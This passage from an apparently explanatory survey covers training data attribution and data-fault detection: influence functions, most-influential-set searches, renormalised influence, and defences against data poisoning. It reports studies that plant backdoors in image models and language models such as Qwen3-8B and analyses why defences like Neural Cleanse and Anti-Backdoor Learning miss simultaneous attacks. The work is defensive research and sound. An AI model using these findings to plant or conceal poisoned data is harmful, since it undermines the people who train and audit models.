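In linear regression, correcting each score for leverage (dividing it by $1-h$) gives the exact effect of removing that example alone. Ranking by these adjusted scores finds the outlier at $10^6$, but can still fail for pairs. For a query with input $x_q$, the joint effect of removing examples $i$ and $j$ on the prediction is

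$$\Delta(\{i,j\})=\frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)(\Delta_i+\Delta_j)+h_{ij}\,x_q^{\top}N^{-1}(x_ir_j+x_jr_i)}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the effect of removing $i$ alone, $r_i$ is the prediction for $i$ minus its label, and $N=\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}$. The cross-leverage $h_{ij}$ measures how strongly the two examples affect each other's predictions. If $h_{ij}=0$, the formula reduces to $\Delta_i+\Delta_j$, and the adjusted ranking finds the best pair. Otherwise, $h_{ij}^2$ in the denominator can amplify the joint effect, while the last term in the numerator can cancel part of it.

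Hu and colleagues give an example of each failure. In one, two neighbouring points with large residuals have the highest single effects, but the best pair is a different cluster with higher leverage. In the other, the two points with the highest single effects partly cancel each other out.

### Removing one example and scoring again

A greedy search removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples, and repeats until it has removed $k$ examples. Kuschnig and colleagues applied this method to influential sets in 2021, although statisticians had long used similar procedures to find outliers.

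Refitting fixes many cases of cancellation. Hu and colleagues prove, for a particular kind of regression data, that an example's new score has the same sign as its contribution to the set already removed. If removing a second example would undo part of the first removal's effect, that example's score is now negative and the search avoids it. They also prove that the search then finds the best pair if that pair includes the example removed first. Refitting does not fix amplification when the first example removed comes from the wrong cluster, because the search never puts an example back.

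Huang and colleagues compared the methods on regressions in which removing at most 1% of the points reverses the sign of a slope. The table shows whether each method found such a set of points, judged by refitting the model without the points the method chose. "Exact" means the method used the true effect of removing each point alone instead of its influence score.

| Data | Points that reverse the slope | Ranking by influence | Ranking by exact effect | Greedy, influence | Greedy, exact |
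|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | 1 of 1,001 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Small distant cluster | 10 of 1,010 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Inputs that barely vary, plus a distant cluster | 10 of 1,010 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gene activity in mouse brain cells | 172 of 65,539 | no | no | yes | yes |
| House prices and pool size | 3 of 340 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of about 130 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

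Re-estimation fixed the failures that involved several points, but it could not fix the one caused by the outlier at $10^6$, because that test allowed only one removal and the influence score had already ranked the wrong point first. Only the greedy search with exact effects passed every test. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 variables, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for ranking by influence.

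These tests are fairly easy to pass, since a method only has to find some small set that reverses the slope. Finding the best set is harder. Konrad and Kuschnig illustrate this with five points, of which the search must remove three. Point A has the largest single effect, so greedy search removes it first. But the best set is the three leftmost points, which do not include A. Each has a smaller effect on its own than A does, yet removing all three flattens the line completely. Once greedy search has removed A, it can no longer reach that set.

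The same thing happens in the example with far and low points. Greedy search removes one low point, then the other, and then a far point, ending at a slope of 0.31 instead of 0.40.

Hu and colleagues also tried greedy search outside linear regression, on a classification task with logistic regression and on MNIST with a small neural network. At every set size they tried, it had a larger average effect than one-pass ranking and was the better method on more of the test examples. The search takes a lot of computation with neural networks. Because training runs differ, they averaged results over five networks, so a full search would retrain five networks for every example removed. They used an approximation to reduce the computation.

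### An exact search for one kind of model

For a regression on one variable, Konrad and Kuschnig found a way to identify the best set without trying them all. Let $b$ be the fitted slope. Give each point a weight $w_i=x_i(bx_i-y_i)$ and a cost $c_i=x_i^2$, and let $T$ be the sum of all the costs. With the sign chosen so that a positive effect is an increase in the slope, the exact effect of removing a set $S$ is

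$$\Delta(S)=\frac{W(S)}{G(S)}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}{T-\sum_{i\in S}c_i}.$$

The numerator sums how strongly each removed point was lowering the slope, and the denominator is the curvature that remains without those points. The ratio of these two simple sums is not itself a simple sum.

The search uses a method that Dinkelbach published in 1967. Let $\eta$ be a guess at the largest possible effect. A set beats this guess if $W(S)-\eta\,G(S)$ is positive, and

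$$W(S)-\eta\,G(S)=\sum_{i\in S}(w_i+\eta c_i)-\eta T.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the best set is therefore the $k$ points with the highest values of $w_i+\eta c_i$. The algorithm starts with $\eta=0$, selects those points, computes their actual joint effect, and repeats with that value as the new $\eta$ until the selected set stops changing. The table below shows the search for three points in the example with far and low points.

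| Round | $\eta$ | Score of a low point | Score of a far point | Score of a sound point | Set selected | Its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Both low, one far | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 2.31 | 2.77 | −0.69 | One low, both far | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 3.60 | −0.60 | One low, both far | 0.40 |

The first round is the same as ranking by influence. Later rounds raise the scores of high-leverage points, which brings the far points into the set. Unlike greedy search, the algorithm can drop a point it selected earlier.

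Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the algorithm always finds the best set, as long as some curvature remains no matter which $k$ points are removed. On small simulated datasets, it matched an exhaustive search every time. With a million points and $k$ set to 100,000, it took less than 0.2 seconds, and it took at most six rounds at every size in that benchmark.

The guarantee covers the slope of a least-squares regression on one variable and predictions that depend linearly on that slope. The regression may control for other variables if it first subtracts their effects from the input and the outcome. The algorithm then treats these adjustments as fixed, although retraining without the removed points could change them. When software has to estimate the adjustments, the size of the largest effect is fairly reliable according to large-sample theory, but the set that produces it can be reliably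 identified only if its effect is clearly larger than that of the next-best set.

Neural networks fall outside this class, but the method can analyse a simple regression built on a frozen network. Konrad and Kuschnig fitted such a regression to 5,749 sentence pairs, using a language model's representations to predict how similar people judged the sentences in each pair to be. For two nearly identical headlines, removing the most influential set of 2,545 pairs pushed the prediction above 1, the top of the scale. The analysis covers only the final regression, so it cannot trace a failure to the data that trained the language model.

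They also applied the exact search to seven microcredit trials. In two of them, removing a single observation reverses the sign of the estimated effect, and removing 15 is enough in every trial. Greedy search often found sets with close to the largest possible effect, but they contained different observations from the best sets. In a trial from Mongolia, one early choice led it away from the best sets for lowering the estimate, and its later choices didn't correct this. A nearly as effective set may be good enough for a company that only wants to repair a model, but a company that used a different set to assign blame could end up blaming a different supplier.

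### Scoring a set by the information it provides

Ranking examples separately can also fill a list with near-copies of one picture. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) avoids this by measuring how much a set of examples reduces uncertainty about the query. The method approximates the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance. It treats two inputs as similar if the network's gradients on them are similar.

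Let $v(D)$ be the variance of the query's prediction given the data $D$. The information loss from removing $S$ is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{v(D\setminus S)}{v(D)}.$$

Information gain, a score that takes less compute, compares the variance before seeing any data with the variance after seeing only $S$. It has diminishing returns, meaning an example adds less to a larger set. For such scores, a greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. Hu and colleagues think the true effects of removal probably lack this property, so the guarantee would not apply to those effects.

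At each step, the search for information gain picks the example $z$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{C_A(z,q)^2}{\sigma^2+v_A(z)},$$

where $A$ is the set chosen so far, $C_A(z,q)$ is the covariance between the predictions for $z$ and the query given $A$, $v_A(z)$ is the variance of the prediction for $z$, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels. Suppose two identical pictures each start with a variance of 1 and a covariance of $c$ with the query. If $\sigma^2=1$, the first copy scores $c^2/2$. Once the search has selected it, the second scores only $c^2/6$.

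The size of this reduction depends on the noise setting. With $\sigma^2=100$, the second copy scores only about 2% less than the first. Tailor and colleagues prove that information gain and information loss agree when the noise is very large, but their formula then becomes a sum over single examples. The correction for redundancy therefore disappears in the setting where the score that takes less compute best matches the original.

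In one experiment, Tailor and colleagues planted ten backdoors in a CIFAR-10 model, one for each class, with 50 poisoned images each. Every backdoor had its own trigger and wrong label. For each of 100 images with a trigger, they checked how many of the 50 responsible training images each method placed in its top 50.

| Method | Share of responsible images found |
|---|---|
| Information loss | 100% |
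| Similarity of the network's internal features | 98.5% |
| Information gain | 97.4% |
| Influence functions | 5.8% |
| Random selection | 1.1% |

The model contained ten backdoors, but each query had only one trigger, so the experiment did not test faults acting together. The random result suggests that each search covered only about 5,000 images, roughly one class, rather than all 50,000. If so, the candidates may not have included poison from the other nine backdoors. Simple feature similarity did almost as well as information loss, so the task was probably easy for any method that looks for images with the same trigger.

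A removal test gave more mixed results. Tailor and colleagues took examples that a model had classified correctly, removed the training data each method selected from the same class, and retrained the model. On Fashion-MNIST, removing the data their methods selected caused more errors than removing any rival's selection. On CIFAR-10, TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, was nearly as good. On a language task, influence functions did better than their methods when the removed sets were small.

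They also used the scores to choose small training sets. A CIFAR-10 model trained on 500 images selected by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for images selected by influence functions. Influence functions did poorly in large part because they selected too many images from some classes.

The method's scores do not distinguish examples that help from examples that harm, which is a drawback for finding faults. Labels also affect the scores only through the trained network's gradients. A correctly labelled stop sign could therefore score as high as a similar one labelled "speed limit". Avoiding redundancy can also hinder a repair, because a company that wants to remove a backdoor needs to find the near-copies too.

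### The best set when there are two faults

All these methods need a value for $k$, and when there are two faults, that choice can determine which one the engineer sees. The following comparison illustrates this with a calculation from the example with far and low points, not an experiment.

| $k$ | Best set | New slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One low point | 0.09 |
| 2 | Both low points | 0.18 |
| 3 | One low point, both far points | 0.40 |
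| 4 | All four faulty points | 1 |
| 5 | All four faulty points, one sound point | 1 |

An engineer who chose $k=2$ would see only the low points and might conclude that the data had a single fault. With $k=3$, the best set mixes points from the two faults and omits one of the points chosen for $k=2$. With $k=5$, it includes a sound point, because the search has to remove five. Hu and colleagues define the problem with at most $k$ examples, so the search could stop at four. The search doesn't identify which points in a set belong to which fault.

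Redundancy can make the best set arbitrary. In the earlier example of two suppliers who each deliver 80 poisoned examples, the backdoor persists until 111 of them are removed. Removing any smaller set is therefore equally ineffective, while removing any 111 poisoned examples eliminates the backdoor. A set of 111 can include anywhere from 31 to 80 examples from a given supplier, and this proportion doesn't show who contributed more.

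A simulation by Konrad and Kuschnig comes closest to testing this situation. They planted two groups of three unusual observations in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 and used machine learning to adjust for other variables. They compared the sets their method found with the best sets calculated from the true relationships. Agreement was nearly perfect when $k$ was 3 or 6, the size of one planted group or both, but much worse when the extra observations had little influence. They conclude that knowing the right $k$ helps, but they measured only the overlap between sets, not how each set divided between the two groups.

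The engineer rarely knows the right $k$. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend plotting the largest effect for a range of set sizes and looking for sudden changes in which observations the set contains. In the example with far and low points, the change between $k=2$ and $k=3$ would be a reason to look for a second fault. They also suggest checking whether the observations share a source.

Even clean data have a most influential set, and the largest effect among 17 trillion sets may be large by chance. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) therefore studies the probability distribution of the largest effect to distinguish excessive influence from ordinary sampling variation. An unusually large effect would still not prove that the data are faulty, since the set might come from a real subgroup that the model describes badly.

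## Faults of different kinds in the same model

Supplier A's wrong labels and supplier B's stickered pictures both train the model to call a stop sign "speed limit", but the model tends to learn them at different speeds. Its loss on a plain stop sign labelled "speed limit" often stays high, because thousands of similar pictures have the right label. Stickered stop signs always have the "speed limit" label, so the model can learn to predict it from the sticker. Once it has, its loss on the stickered pictures can fall below its loss on ordinary ones.

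A search tuned to one of these faults can therefore miss the other. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses high self-influence as the sign of a wrong label. Self-influence depends on the size of an example's gradient, which is usually large when the loss is high. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence against poisoning, instead treats the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs (passes through the training data) as poison. On the road-sign data, a self-influence ranking would probably put the stickered pictures near the bottom, and Anti-Backdoor Learning would leave most of the wrong labels in place.

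### The low-loss penalty

The problem also affects tracebacks that start from a query. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that gradient-based scores shrink along with an example's loss. Two-class logistic regression shows why. If the model gives probability $p$ to the label of a training example $z$, the loss is $-\ln p$ and the length of the gradient is

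$$\lVert g_z\rVert=(1-p)\,\lVert x_z\rVert,$$

where $x_z$ is the input. An example with $p=0.1$ has a loss of 2.3 and a factor $1-p$ of 0.9. With $p=0.999$, the loss is 0.001 and the factor is also 0.001. If the two inputs are equally long, one gradient is 900 times longer than the other. Influence functions and TracIn both multiply this gradient by the query's gradient, so the confidently learned example gets a much smaller score.

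Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that, for a model with a single output and a common loss such as the logistic or squared loss, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient with respect to that output. The rule mostly holds for models with several classes too.

An example with low loss can still be harmful. Poisoned examples affect the model as a group, and the loss on each one is low partly because the model has learned the same rule from the others.

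The first experiment, designed to be easy, added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained only on the photographs misclassified zeros 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Networks trained with the planted zeros always called a new zero an airplane, so the 150 images caused that answer.

For each of 30 networks, the researchers traced the answer to one new zero with four methods: influence functions, TracIn, a variant of TracIn that scores every training example at every checkpoint, and representer points, which compare features in the network's last layer. None of the methods consistently ranked the planted zeros among the five most influential images. Influence functions ranked frogs in the top five, although frogs belonged to the other class.

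The network's loss on the planted zeros was often several orders of magnitude lower than its loss on the photographs. Influence functions and representer points did worst, since they use only the finished model. The two versions of TracIn also use earlier stages of training, when the loss on the zeros was still high.

Ordinary TracIn also gave far more credit to planted zeros that happened to come early in the third epoch than to later ones, because the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude during that epoch. This supports the earlier deduction that TracIn favours whichever supplier's poison the model sees first. The checkpoint variant largely avoids this bias by scoring all examples at the same points in training, and it did better than ordinary TracIn.

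### Renormalised influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to keep the direction of each gradient and discard its length. For influence functions, the predicted effect of removing $z$ changes from

$$\frac1n\,g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z\qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac1n\,g_q^{\top}H^{-1}\frac{g_z}{\lVert g_z\rVert}.$$

The query's gradient $g_q$ needs no such treatment here, because its length is the same for every training example and doesn't affect the ranking.

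With several checkpoints, the query's gradient does need rescaling. Its length changes during training, and a single checkpoint where it is very long could dominate the total. The renormalised version of checkpoint TracIn therefore divides by both lengths:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z,q)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\rVert}.$$

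GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for the query, (0.3, 0.4) for a mislabelled picture and (0.001, 0) for a stickered picture. The pictures' dot products with the query are 0.3 and 0.001, so the mislabelled picture looks 300 times as influential. Dividing each product by the length of that picture's gradient, 0.5 and 0.001 respectively, gives 0.6 and 1, so the stickered picture now ranks first.

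A further refinement rescales each layer's gradient separately. In one network, the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the query's gradient. Without the rescaling, those two layers would largely determine the similarity.

On the frogs, airplanes and zeros, renormalisation increased the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times. This measure is 1 if all planted examples rank above all others, and about 0.015 here for a random ranking. The five highest-ranked images were now consistently zeros, and GAS did best. The correction also helped with ordinary data. When the researchers removed highly ranked photographs and retrained, removing those chosen by the renormalised rankings caused at least as many errors on the query as removing those chosen by the original rankings.

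The correction has drawbacks for an engineer who suspects several kinds of fault. Gradient length is part of the effect that an influence function estimates, so a renormalised score can rank suspects but no longer predicts what deleting them would do. Renormalising can also remove the usual sign of a wrong label, which is an example's score with itself. Under GAS, this score is the same for every example because the cosine similarity of a gradient with itself is always 1. An engineer looking for both faults would therefore need a second score for the wrong labels.

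### Finding the target of an attack

Hammoudeh and Lowd also built a tool, FIT, that doesn't need a reported failure and instead looks for inputs an attacker may have targeted. For each test input, it computes the influence $v_i$ of every training example and converts it into an anomaly score,

$$\frac{v_i-\operatorname{median}(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $Q$ is a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. It then ranks the test inputs by their $\kappa$-th largest anomaly score, with $\kappa$ chosen in advance. An ordinary input has few extremely influential training examples, while the target of an attack should have a whole group of them.

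Once FIT finds a likely target, it removes the training examples whose scores exceed a cutoff, retrains the model and rescores the data. It repeats this until the model stops giving the attacker's answer. The table shows the results with GAS on four attacks. The two poisoning attacks each target one input or phrase.

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in test accuracy (points) |
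|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Image poisoning | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The attack on the chosen target always failed afterwards because the procedure runs until it does, so the effect on other targets is a better test. In the speech data, a burst of noise made the model classify each digit as the next one up. Cleaning the data for a single recording cut the attack's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7%. But the researchers evaluated each pair of digits separately, and all the pairs used the same kind of trigger, so this result doesn't show that repairing one fault would remove a different one.

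The repeated retraining should help when either fault alone is enough to cause the customer's error. If the tool removes only the stickers or only the wrong labels, the error persists and the search continues. If the error needs both faults, the search stops after the tool removes one, and the other stays in the data. These are deductions from the procedure. Hammoudeh and Lowd also warn that their approach may miss an attack with fewer than $\kappa$ examples, or one that makes up around 10% of the data and so no longer looks unusual. A large batch of wrong labels could be hard to find for the same reason.

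### How quickly a model learns poison

Poisoned examples don't always have a low loss. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied how quickly models learn a backdoor by gradually increasing the weight $\beta$ of the poisoned examples from 0 to 1:

$$w(\beta)=\arg\min_w\; L(D_{\text{clean}},w)+\beta L(D_{\text{poison}},w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

Here $w$ denotes the model's parameters, and $\lambda\,\Omega(w)$ is a penalty that keeps the model simple. They then measured how fast the loss on test inputs with the trigger fell as $\beta$ grew. At $\beta=0$, this rate is a sum of influence functions over pairs of poisoned training examples and test inputs.

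Models learned a backdoor faster when they were more complex, when a larger share of the data was poisoned and when the trigger was larger or more visible. With a strong enough penalty, some models barely learned the backdoor but remained accurate on clean data. The loss on supplier B's pictures would therefore depend on both how the company trained its model and what the supplier did. A defence that checks only for low losses could detect a backdoor in one model and miss it in another.

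### Seven backdoors in one model

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tested what happens when training data contain several attacks at once. They planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 and six in a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The triggers included small marks, faint patterns across the whole image and changes to image frequencies. Each attack had its own target class, and no image contained more than one trigger. They poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the traffic signs.

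The models learned all the backdoors at once, to varying degrees. On average, the attacks succeeded 81% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 89% on the traffic signs. Accuracy on clean images was 91.8% and 97.1%, almost the same as the averages for models with a single backdoor (91.9% and 97.6%). A company that checked only accuracy on clean images would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

The attacks also affected one another. On traffic signs, an attack triggered by a single altered pixel worked only 1% of the time alone, but 93% of the time alongside the other five. Alex and colleagues suspect that another attack, which put a small patch in the same corner, made the network more sensitive to that corner. On CIFAR-10, the single-pixel attack's success rate fell from 67% alone to 35% alongside the other attacks.

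If Alex and colleagues' explanation is right, the patched images helped cause the single-pixel failures on traffic signs, even though those failures had a different trigger and a different wrong label. A traceback that looked for training images resembling the failure would probably miss the patched images. Removing only those images and retraining would test the explanation, but Alex and colleagues don't report doing this.

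### Which assumptions failed

They then tried six existing defences. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks after each defence, first when each attack was alone in the data and then when all were present. The last row is BaDLoss, a new defence they propose.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | Traffic signs, alone | Traffic signs, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 81% | 74% | 89% |
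| Neural Cleanse | 56% | 81% | 10% | 89% |
| Activation Clustering | 66% | 83% | 60% | 89% |
| Spectral Signatures | 22% | 46% | 51% | 81% |
| Frequency Analysis | 10% | 29% | 61% | 74% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 81% | 64% | 45% | 86% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 51% | 67% | 70% | 82% |
| BaDLoss | 4% | 8% | 33% | 10% |

Alex and colleagues report that other defences left average success at 64% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on traffic signs. Those averages include the undefended model, and without it they are 62% and 83%.

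Neural Cleanse is the clearest case of one attack hiding another. For each class, it finds the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class, and it flags classes where this change is unusually small compared with the median. When seven of ten classes have a backdoor, the median is also small, so none of the backdoored classes stands out. This effect, called masking, explains the CIFAR-10 result well but the traffic-sign result less well, since six attacked classes out of 43 should hardly move the median.

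Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures assume that poisoned images differ from the other images of their class in the network's last layer, either by forming a separate cluster or by standing out along the main direction of variation. Activation Clustering reduced the success rate of the frequency attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.6% when it was the only attack, but left it at 99.8% when the other attacks were present. Each class had at most one attack, so the difference can't be due to several attacks mixing within a class. Learning several triggers may change how a network represents each of them, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

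Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that networks learn poisoned data faster than clean data. Alex and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks learned some attacks faster than clean data and others more slowly, so the images with the lowest loss included only some of the poison. In one attack, which added a faint random pattern to images, the poisoned images were harder to learn than clean ones when they were rare and easier when they were common.

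Frequency Analysis relies on a detector trained to recognise a fixed set of artificial patterns. Its low attack success rates on CIFAR-10 are misleading, because it discarded so much data that accuracy on clean images fell to 9.8%, about the level of guessing. That accuracy was only 33% even with single attacks, so having several attacks was not the main problem.

Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of each image that produces the same response inside the network as the whole image. It assumes that poisoned images depend on a small feature, so it removes the 15% of images where that part is smallest. On CIFAR-10, it stopped one attack that used a faint pattern across the whole image when that was the only attack, but the same attack succeeded 95% of the time when other attacks were present. Because all the images share one ranking, poisoned images that need a larger part can fall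 outside the 15%.

### Comparing whole loss curves

BaDLoss avoids deciding in advance whether poison should have a high or a low loss. It needs 250 examples known to be clean, which it includes in the training data. During 30 epochs of training, it records the loss on every example, which gives each one a curve $s_z=(L(z,\theta_1),\dots,L(z,\theta_{30}))$. The suspicion score is the average distance to the 50 nearest clean curves:

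$$\frac1{50}\sum_{c\in N(z)}\lVert s_z-s_c\rVert .$$

Training with several attacks can cause sudden jumps in the average loss, so the method leaves out epochs where this happens. It then discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

This lowered the attacks' average success rate to 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on traffic signs. A striped-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 (34%) and the frequency attack on traffic signs (49%) remained fairly strong. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.3 and 2.3 percentage points.

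BaDLoss discards 40% of the data when only 8% to 10% is poison, so at least three quarters of the discarded images must have been clean. Alex and colleagues warn that this may harm rare classes most. Three of the other defences removed only 15%, so part of BaDLoss's advantage may come from removing more data. An attacker could also design poison whose loss curves resemble those of clean data.

The experiment tests detection, not attribution. BaDLoss doesn't start from a model failure, and its score doesn't show which discarded images caused which error or how many attacks there were. It might also catch mislabeled images, since their loss curves are unusual too, but the study planted only backdoors and so didn't test this.

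Backdoors can also be linked inside a language model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes training two to four backdoors into one model, then fine-tuning it to ignore one known trigger. In 52 of 60 cases, this also reduced another backdoor's success rate to below 5%. This repair does not involve searching for the responsible data. If fixing one backdoor often disables others, a successful repair is weak evidence that the engineer found the fault that caused the original failure.

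### Comparing influence methods on planted backdoors

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, argue that planted poison is a better test of influence methods than leave-one-out retraining, because leave-one-out results are unstable. They trained small networks on about 1,000 handwritten digits or letters and changed only the random initial parameters between runs. On the digits, the average rank correlation between two runs was 0.04 for leave-one-out effects, 0.01 for influence functions, and 0.83 for checkpoint TracIn.

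One recommendation is to average scores over several training runs. With averaged scores, TracIn was the best method for finding poisoned examples on both datasets. The other methods, including influence functions, did well on one dataset and failed on the other. Stability alone was not enough for good detection. Representer points had a rank correlation of 0.91 between runs but did worse than TracIn.

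In a more recent comparison, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 school science questions. In 500 of them, a trigger appeared in a particular context with a wrong answer. Another 500 contained the same trigger in a harmless context with the right answer, so a method that only looked for the trigger would also flag these harmless examples.

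The results depended heavily on the measure of the model's behaviour on the query. TracIn's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.48 with the loss over the whole response and 0.87 with the logit of the wrong answer, which is the raw score the model gives that answer before converting scores to probabilities. None of the three other gradient-based methods exceeded 0.23 with any measure, and random selection scored 0.11. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest with the logit cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 5%, about as much as removing all the poisoned examples did.

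The low-loss penalty may explain part of this difference. When a model is confident in its answer to the query, the gradient of the query's loss is small, but the gradient of the logit need not be. The penalty can't explain all of it, because in a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong, switching from the loss to the logit improved TracIn's score from 0.35 to 0.60 but reduced the score of an influence-function method from 0.54 to 0.42.

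### Two kinds of error in one training set

Data valuation methods, which score how useful each training example is, also have difficulty handling different kinds of fault. *KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods on image and text datasets in which 20% of the examples had either noisy inputs or wrong labels. LAVA, which compares the training data with clean data, did well on some noisy inputs. Data-OOB, which uses many models trained on random samples, did well on some wrong labels, but neither method was reliable on both kinds of fault.

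Their own method combines two signals. If $B$ is an input's average similarity to a clean dataset, $A$ its average similarity to the training data, and $R$ the disagreement between its label and a classifier trained on the clean data, its value is

$$(1-\lambda)(B-A)-\lambda R .$$

The method ranked first in six of eight tests and second in the other two. Its classifier isn't trained on the suspect data, so it can't become confident in a wrong label by learning a trigger. But the method doesn't trace a particular failure to training data, and the weight $\lambda$ affects which kind of fault ranks highest. Zhu and colleagues mention a test on a mixture of noisy inputs and wrong labels, but report results only for each fault separately.

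Li, Zhao and colleagues put two kinds of error in the same training set. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 clean science questions, plus 500 with wrong answers and 500 with explanations taken from other questions. They then scored how well each method found one kind of error, counting the other kind as clean. A random ranking would score about 0.10.

Measures based on the answer's logit were good at finding the wrong answers, scoring 0.64 to 0.94 depending on the method. The loss on the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13 on the same examples. The order reversed for mismatched explanations, where a simple comparison of gradients scored 0.60 with the loss on the explanation and 0.24 with the answer margin, which is the answer's lead over its strongest alternative. The same reversal appeared in two other language models.

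This is direct evidence that the choice of query can determine which fault an engineer finds, even with the same model and training data. The loss over the whole response was not a good compromise. It found the mismatched explanations better than the wrong answers, probably because an answer is only a small part of the response.

The two errors affected different parts of the response. This made them easier to separate than supplier A's wrong labels and supplier B's stickers, which both lead to the same wrong answer. No published study seems to have tested attribution on a training set that combines wrong labels or poison with spurious cues (features that happen to accompany a label) or with a shift in the kind of data collected.

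## Sorting failures by cause before tracing them

A company that looks for misread signs will usually find many. It could trace each photograph separately, which produces a ranked list for each one, or pool them all into one query. It could also sort the failures into groups that seem to share a cause and trace each group.

### How pooling hides the rarer fault

The scores in this table are invented. Of 100 misread photographs, 90 show stop signs that the model called "speed limit", and 10 show yield signs that it called "no entry". A positive score means a training picture pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

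| Training picture | Score for the stop-sign errors | Score for the yield-sign errors | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign labelled "speed limit" | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Blurred stop sign labelled "speed limit" | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Speed limit sign with the right label | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Yield sign labelled "no entry" | −1 | 8 | −0.1 |

The mislabelled yield sign is the main cause of ten errors, but the pooled ranking puts it last, below a correctly labelled picture. Its negative score even suggests that it helped the model. Adding more photographs in the same proportions would not change this, but tracing the ten yield-sign errors separately puts the mislabelled sign first.

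A photograph with a longer gradient also counts for more in the pool. As with training examples, the gradient's length in two-class logistic regression is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the label used to measure the loss. Suppose the model answers "speed limit" with probability 0.999 for a stickered stop sign and 0.6 for a blurred one. If we measure the loss against the model's own answer, $1-p$ is 0.001 for the stickered sign and 0.4 for the blurred one, so one blurred photograph weighs as much as 400 stickered ones when their input vectors are equally long. With the correct label, the values are 0.999 and 0.6, so a stickered photograph weighs only about 1.7 times as much as a blurred one.

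Other ways of combining scores can help. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) compares several for choosing training data that serve many tasks. One averages each example's scores within each task and uses the highest average as the example's overall score. In the road-sign table, this gives the mislabelled yield sign a score of 8 and puts it first. This method can still select too little data for tasks with lower scores overall, so the paper also describes a sampling rule that selects more for them. A traceback can avoid this problem by ranking the training data separately for each group, but this requires forming the groups first.

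Software engineers face the same problem when a program has several bugs. According to *A Comprehensive Empirical Investigation on Failure Clustering in Parallel Debugging* (2022), each additional bug reduces the share of failed tests that any one bug explains. With perfect clustering, one bug explains all the failures in each group, so the faulty line of code ranks higher among the suspected lines. *CAFD* (2026) applies a version of this idea to neural networks, using a method by Aghababaeyan and colleagues that clusters misclassified images by their visual features and counts each cluster as one root cause. But images that look alike may have failed for different reasons, and training data attribution offers a more direct way to compare them.

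### Clustering errors by their influences

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, a method that groups test examples by the training data that influenced the model's predictions on them. Each group is called a slice. A good slice is coherent, meaning that the incorrect predictions in it are "wrong for the same reason".

To make this precise, they represent a test example $q$ by its influence explanation, a list of the influence of every training example on it:

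$$E(q)=\big(I(z_1,q),\dots,I(z_n,q)\big).$$

A slice is coherent if the distances between its members' explanations are small. In the road-sign table, every stop-sign error has the explanation (5, 4, 1, −1) and every yield-sign error has (0, 0, 0, 8), so the two kinds of error are far apart.

A real explanation has as many entries as there are training examples, which makes it too long to cluster easily. InfEmbed therefore compresses it:

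1. **Approximate the inverse Hessian.** A low-rank approximation, $H^{-1}\approx M\Lambda^{-1}M^{\top}$, keeps a small number of directions in which the loss curves strongly. The columns of $M$ are these directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the curvature along each.
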